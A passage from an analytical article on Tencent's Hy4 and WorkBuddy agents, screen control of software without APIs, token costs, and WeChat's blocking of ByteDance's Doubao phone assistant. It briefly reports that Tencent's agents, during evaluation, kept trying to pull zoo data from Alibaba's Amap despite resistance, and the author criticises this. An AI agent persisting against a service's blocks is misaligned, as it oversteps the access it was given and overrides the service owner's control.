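The November commentaries discuss Hy4 mostly in connection with office work. Wu Jianan (吴佳楠) covered the launch for the 21st Century Business Herald on 4 November in *腾讯混元Hy4发布，胜负手押在办公协同*, whose headline calls office collaboration Tencent's decisive bet. On 9 November, Qin Sanqian (秦三钱) of Bohu Finance wrote in *模型追上第一梯队，腾讯AI还差什么？* that Hy4 had extended Tencent's models into getting work done. Qin's examples of software Hy4 can operate are Blender and CAD, the same ones Tencent gives.

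Qin also connects Hy4 with Buddy One, which Tencent launched on 29 October. Buddy One makes WorkBuddy the main workspace and links it to Tencent's meeting, document, file-storage and knowledge-base products. This is good evidence that Tencent wants its agent at the centre of office work. But Tencent owns all of those products, so it can link them without a model that can click.

A good model is no longer enough for investors, who now want to know what AI spending will earn. Qin notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just reported 103 percent growth in cloud revenue, but its shares fell 12.64 percent on the next trading day. This pressure from investors may be one reason commentators look past Hy4's scores to something as large as WeChat.

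### From a missing API to Hy4

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Much useful software has no API that an outside program can call.
2. A model that can operate a screen doesn't need one.
3. Tencent owns the places where people do the work, such as WeChat and WeCom.
4. Hy4 is therefore the means of automating that work.

Missing APIs are a problem in old business systems, and even a few programs without one can prevent a lot of automation. Suppose four in five of a company's programs have a usable API, and a typical process involves three programs. If the programs without one are spread at random, only 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of the processes can run entirely through APIs.

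With mini-programs, the obstacle is mostly WeChat's policy. WeChat's own AI can call their functions, but outside agents have no comparable way to do so. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 so that any model could connect to any tool. Wang objects that WeChat has adopted the terms "MCP" and "skill" for connections that serve only WeChat's AI. The objection is slightly overstated, since one of Wang's own examples is a WeChat Pay skill that works in Cursor, an outside coding tool. However, that skill helps programmers add payments to their products and doesn't let an outside agent make purchases.

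A model that operates software through the screen doesn't need an API, but it still needs an account, the tolerance of whoever runs the software, and the ability to read the screen accurately. Tencent admits that Hy4 trails the best closed models, and the gap is especially wide on the company's hardest internal tests, including those for long development jobs and for answering questions about images, according to Zhidongxi. Answering questions about images is related to reading a crowded ERP page, though the images in the tests may be quite different from such pages.

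Tencent also owns less of the software Chinese companies use than the argument requires. It owns WeChat and WeCom, but many companies handle approvals in Alibaba's DingTalk or ByteDance's Feishu, and most buy their ERP from a specialist vendor.

The main weakness is that Tencent rarely owns the programs that lack an API. It can give its agent direct access to its own software. The agent may need to operate other companies' software through the screen, but owning WeChat gives Tencent no special rights there.

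| Software | Can Tencent build direct access? | Need for screen control |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-programs | yes, from the submitted code or developers' skills | small, mainly for live pages the code doesn't cover |
| WeCom chats, documents and approvals | yes | small |
| Tencent's internal ERP | yes, and it has done so | none for the connected functions |
| Another vendor's current ERP | only if the vendor offers an interface | depends on the interface |
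| An old program whose vendor has closed | rarely | large |

Screen control is therefore probably worth more to Tencent in other companies' software than in WeChat. The commentators put more emphasis on WeChat, although this conclusion is consistent with their argument about ERP software.

### What a billion orders would cost

Tencent also has a financial reason to prefer that an AI call WeChat's functions rather than click through the app. Cheng points out in China Daily that every interaction with an AI uses tokens, which somebody has to pay for.

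If ordering a latte takes eight taps, and each step uses 2,000 new tokens and 300 output tokens as in the goods receipt example, the order costs about 0.16 yuan at Hy4's list prices. The skill needs four decisions from the model, two for function calls and two for cards. If each decision uses 1,000 new tokens and 300 output tokens, the order costs about 0.05 yuan.

| One order a day from each of | By screen, per day | By skill, per day |
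|---|---|---|
| Xiaowei's 30 million daily users | 4.7 million yuan | 1.4 million yuan |
| WeChat's 1,449 million monthly accounts | 229 million yuan | 70 million yuan |

Tencent could easily afford the costs in the first row. The second row is an extreme case, in which the screen method would cost about 21 billion yuan over a quarter. That is a tenth of Tencent's second-quarter revenue, which TechNode's *Tencent Plans Larger Hy4 Model After Hy3 Usage Jumps 68-Fold* (2026) puts at 204.79 billion yuan. The skills would cost about 3 percent. Xiaowei has no known connection with Hy4, and Tencent's own costs should be lower than its prices, so only the ratio between the methods' costs is of much use.

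People may not want this many automated orders. Fu Weigang, head of the SIFL Institute, told China Daily in June that users still have reservations about letting AI make decisions for them. Fu also thought that many automated functions had yet to prove useful once the attraction of low prices wore off. Most people couldn't try Xiaowei at that point, and its growth since then suggests at least some demand, though people who only ask it to summarise chats also count as users.

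### Does it have to be Hy4?

Owning the workplace software also helps Tencent improve its models, a benefit the table leaves out. In its July launch statement for Hy3, Tencent (2026) describes tasks from WorkBuddy as valuable input for developing its models. Qin sees the same pattern across releases, in which Tencent puts a preview into its products, collects the problems users run into and fixes them in the final version. If thousands of companies use WorkBuddy in their ERP systems, Tencent could learn where its agent fails on screens that no public test covers. However, the July statement mentions only script generation and workflows and doesn't discuss operating a screen.

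That advantage would belong to WorkBuddy as much as to Hy4, since WorkBuddy also runs other models. If another model were better at reading an old stock program, a company could switch to it and keep everything else.

The open weights weaken the link further. Other companies can now build their own agents with Hy4, but Tencent has no obligation to let those agents into WeChat. Access depends on who controls the account and the app. An agent that has permission to use WeChat could complete more orders with a mediocre model than an agent with an excellent model that gets logged out.

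### What Tencent has said about a WeChat agent

Tencent's executives discussed an agent in WeChat well before Hy4. On the results call in November 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that WeChat would eventually have an AI agent that could complete many tasks for users inside the app. He based this on what WeChat already contained, such as its social network, content, mini-programs and payments. Such an agent doesn't need to read screens if WeChat can give it the same information directly.

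Dowson Tong, a senior executive vice president, spoke about Hy4 at a Tencent conference on 29 October 2026, six days before the launch. According to TechNode's *Tencent says upcoming Hy4 and Hy4 flash models will support visual understanding* (2026), Tong said that the full model would be better at tasks requiring sustained reasoning and execution, including real productivity workflows, and that Tencent was developing its models and products together. This supports the idea that Tencent designed Hy4 with WorkBuddy in mind, but TechNode's short report doesn't mention WeChat, approvals or ERP.

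The user figures for Xiaowei and WorkBuddy released with the third-quarter results in November show that people use both products, but not how many tasks the agents complete or which models they run.

Tencent has documented one use of its Hy models inside WeChat, in customer-service assistants on Official Accounts, the pages where businesses publish articles and answer messages. According to Tencent's Hy3 statement, Hy3 helps these assistants understand vague questions by taking earlier messages into account. The assistants answer customers in text and do not operate any software.

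Hy4 is also available in WeCom's AI assistant, according to Dotson. This is probably the closest Tencent has come to what the commentators describe, since many employees receive and approve requests in WeCom. Dotson doesn't explain what the assistant uses Hy4 for, and it could be something as simple as summarising long email threads.

By early December 2026, the different pieces stood as follows:

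| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Shipped | Hy4 in WorkBuddy and WeCom's AI assistant; Hy3 in customer service on Official Accounts |
| In testing | WorkBuddy's control of desktop programs; Xiaowei in WeChat; Dayuan in WeCom |
| Announced | general submission of developer-written skills, which WeChat had not opened by late October |
| Inferred | Hy4 operating mini-programs; Hy4 as the standard way to automate approvals and ERP |

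A company can already combine some of these and have WorkBuddy, with Hy4 selected, fill in a form in its ERP. But Tencent would be supplying a general tool, and the customer would have to find out whether it works on that form.

### The Doubao phone

Tencent had to decide how to handle another company's AI agent in WeChat almost a year before Hy4 could operate a screen. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a handset from ZTE's nubia brand. The two companies had built the assistant into the phone's operating system and given it permission to see the screen and simulate touches in other apps. A user could ask it to compare prices in several shopping apps or to send a message on WeChat.

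Users soon reported that WeChat logged them out or behaved abnormally when the assistant operated it. On 3 December, ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to use WeChat.

ByteDance denied that the assistant did anything resembling hacking. It said the assistant needed the user's authorisation and left sensitive steps, such as payments and identity checks, to the user. ByteDance also said it did not store screen contents on its servers or use them for training. People at WeChat told Chinese media that Tencent had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably set off existing security controls.

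WeChat's explanation is plausible. Spammers also use software that simulates touches, and a system that looks for such touches can't easily tell whether the account's owner asked for them. But Tencent also had a commercial reason to keep the assistant out. If people tell their phone to order lunch, and the phone chooses the app, WeChat loses control over which restaurant they see. Either explanation would account for the logouts.

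Two days later, ByteDance restricted the assistant in financial apps and some games, and stopped it from collecting rewards that apps offer people for using them. Those restrictions suggest that at least some of the objections were reasonable, since an app that pays people to view adverts gains nothing when software views them instead.

Tencent's position hardened in January. It had earlier said only that an automatic control had happened to go off, but at a staff meeting that month its chief executive, Pony Ma, criticised tools that send recordings of users' screens to the cloud as unsafe and irresponsible, according to Chinese press reports.

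In June, WeChat opened mini-programs to an AI assistant, but only its own. This restriction is consistent with concern about security, because WeChat can require a card before each payment and check every skill. It is also consistent with wanting to keep the business. WeChat could settle the question by offering outside assistants the same skills under the same rules, with the user's permission. If it refused to do so, security would be a much less convincing explanation.

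### The same standard for WorkBuddy

WorkBuddy now does on a computer much of what the Doubao assistant did on a phone. With the user's permission, it reads and clicks in another company's program. If the user has selected Hy4 on Tencent's servers, WorkBuddy also has to send what it reads to the cloud, as screenshots or in some other form. Taken literally, Ma's objection would apply to that too.

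Doubao had system-level powers that an ordinary phone app can't get, whereas people install WorkBuddy themselves. Companies have also used RPA on office computers for years, so software vendors are more used to automated clicks on them. And WeChat holds private messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them, unlike a warehouse program, which holds one company's stock records.

That last difference is a good reason to be strict about WeChat, but it applies to Tencent's own agent too. In Zhidongxi's trial, Hy4 scrolled through a WeChat group and summarised it. The other members of the group presumably had no more say in this than they would have had with Doubao. One trial doesn't show how WeChat treats outside agents on a desktop computer, where its controls may be looser than on a phone.

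The rule closest to current practice seems to be that an agent may work wherever the software doesn't stop it. This would allow WorkBuddy and exclude Doubao, but it also leaves vendors free to block WorkBuddy as WeChat blocked Doubao. If the user's consent were enough, Doubao should have been able to operate WeChat. If the software's owner also had to agree, WorkBuddy should ask the vendor of the warehouse program, but 凤凰网科技's report on the feature mentions only permissions that the user grants.

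Tencent's agents have already met such resistance from a competitor, when they kept trying to get zoo data from Amap, which Alibaba owns. Tencent was only evaluating those agents, so the episode is not evidence of company policy. But it is hard to defend both the agents' behavior and the exclusion of Doubao.

For ERP, the risk of being blocked depends on the vendor. A vendor that has gone out of business can't block WorkBuddy, and a company that runs its own copy of an old program can decide for itself, within its licence. A vendor that sells a current cloud ERP, and perhaps its own agent, has both the means and a motive to block it. A buyer who plans to rely on screen control for several years should therefore get the vendor's written permission, even if the first trial works.

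### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba faces fewer access problems within its own group because it owns many of the services people need. In January 2026, it connected its Qwen assistant to the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay, the travel service Fliggy and the map service Amap, so that users could order food or plan a trip in a conversation. WeChat's strategy is similar but depends on mini-programs from other companies.

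ByteDance can link its Doubao chatbot to the shop inside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in a similar way. But it has no messaging app as widespread as WeChat and no payment service as common as Alipay. To offer an assistant for everything on a phone, it had to operate other companies' apps through their screens, and those companies could block it.

All three companies therefore have reason to use direct connections in their own services and reserve screen control for other companies' services. They could instead negotiate access to those services. JD and Meituan, both competitors of Alibaba, joined the first trial of WeChat's scheme, which gives Xiaowei access to their services without any dispute over automated taps.

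Under this arrangement, a small bakery that sells through both Taobao and a WeChat mini-program may have to prepare its menu separately for Qwen and Xiaowei. A single agent that could operate both apps on screen would avoid the duplicate work, but only if Alibaba and Tencent both allowed it.
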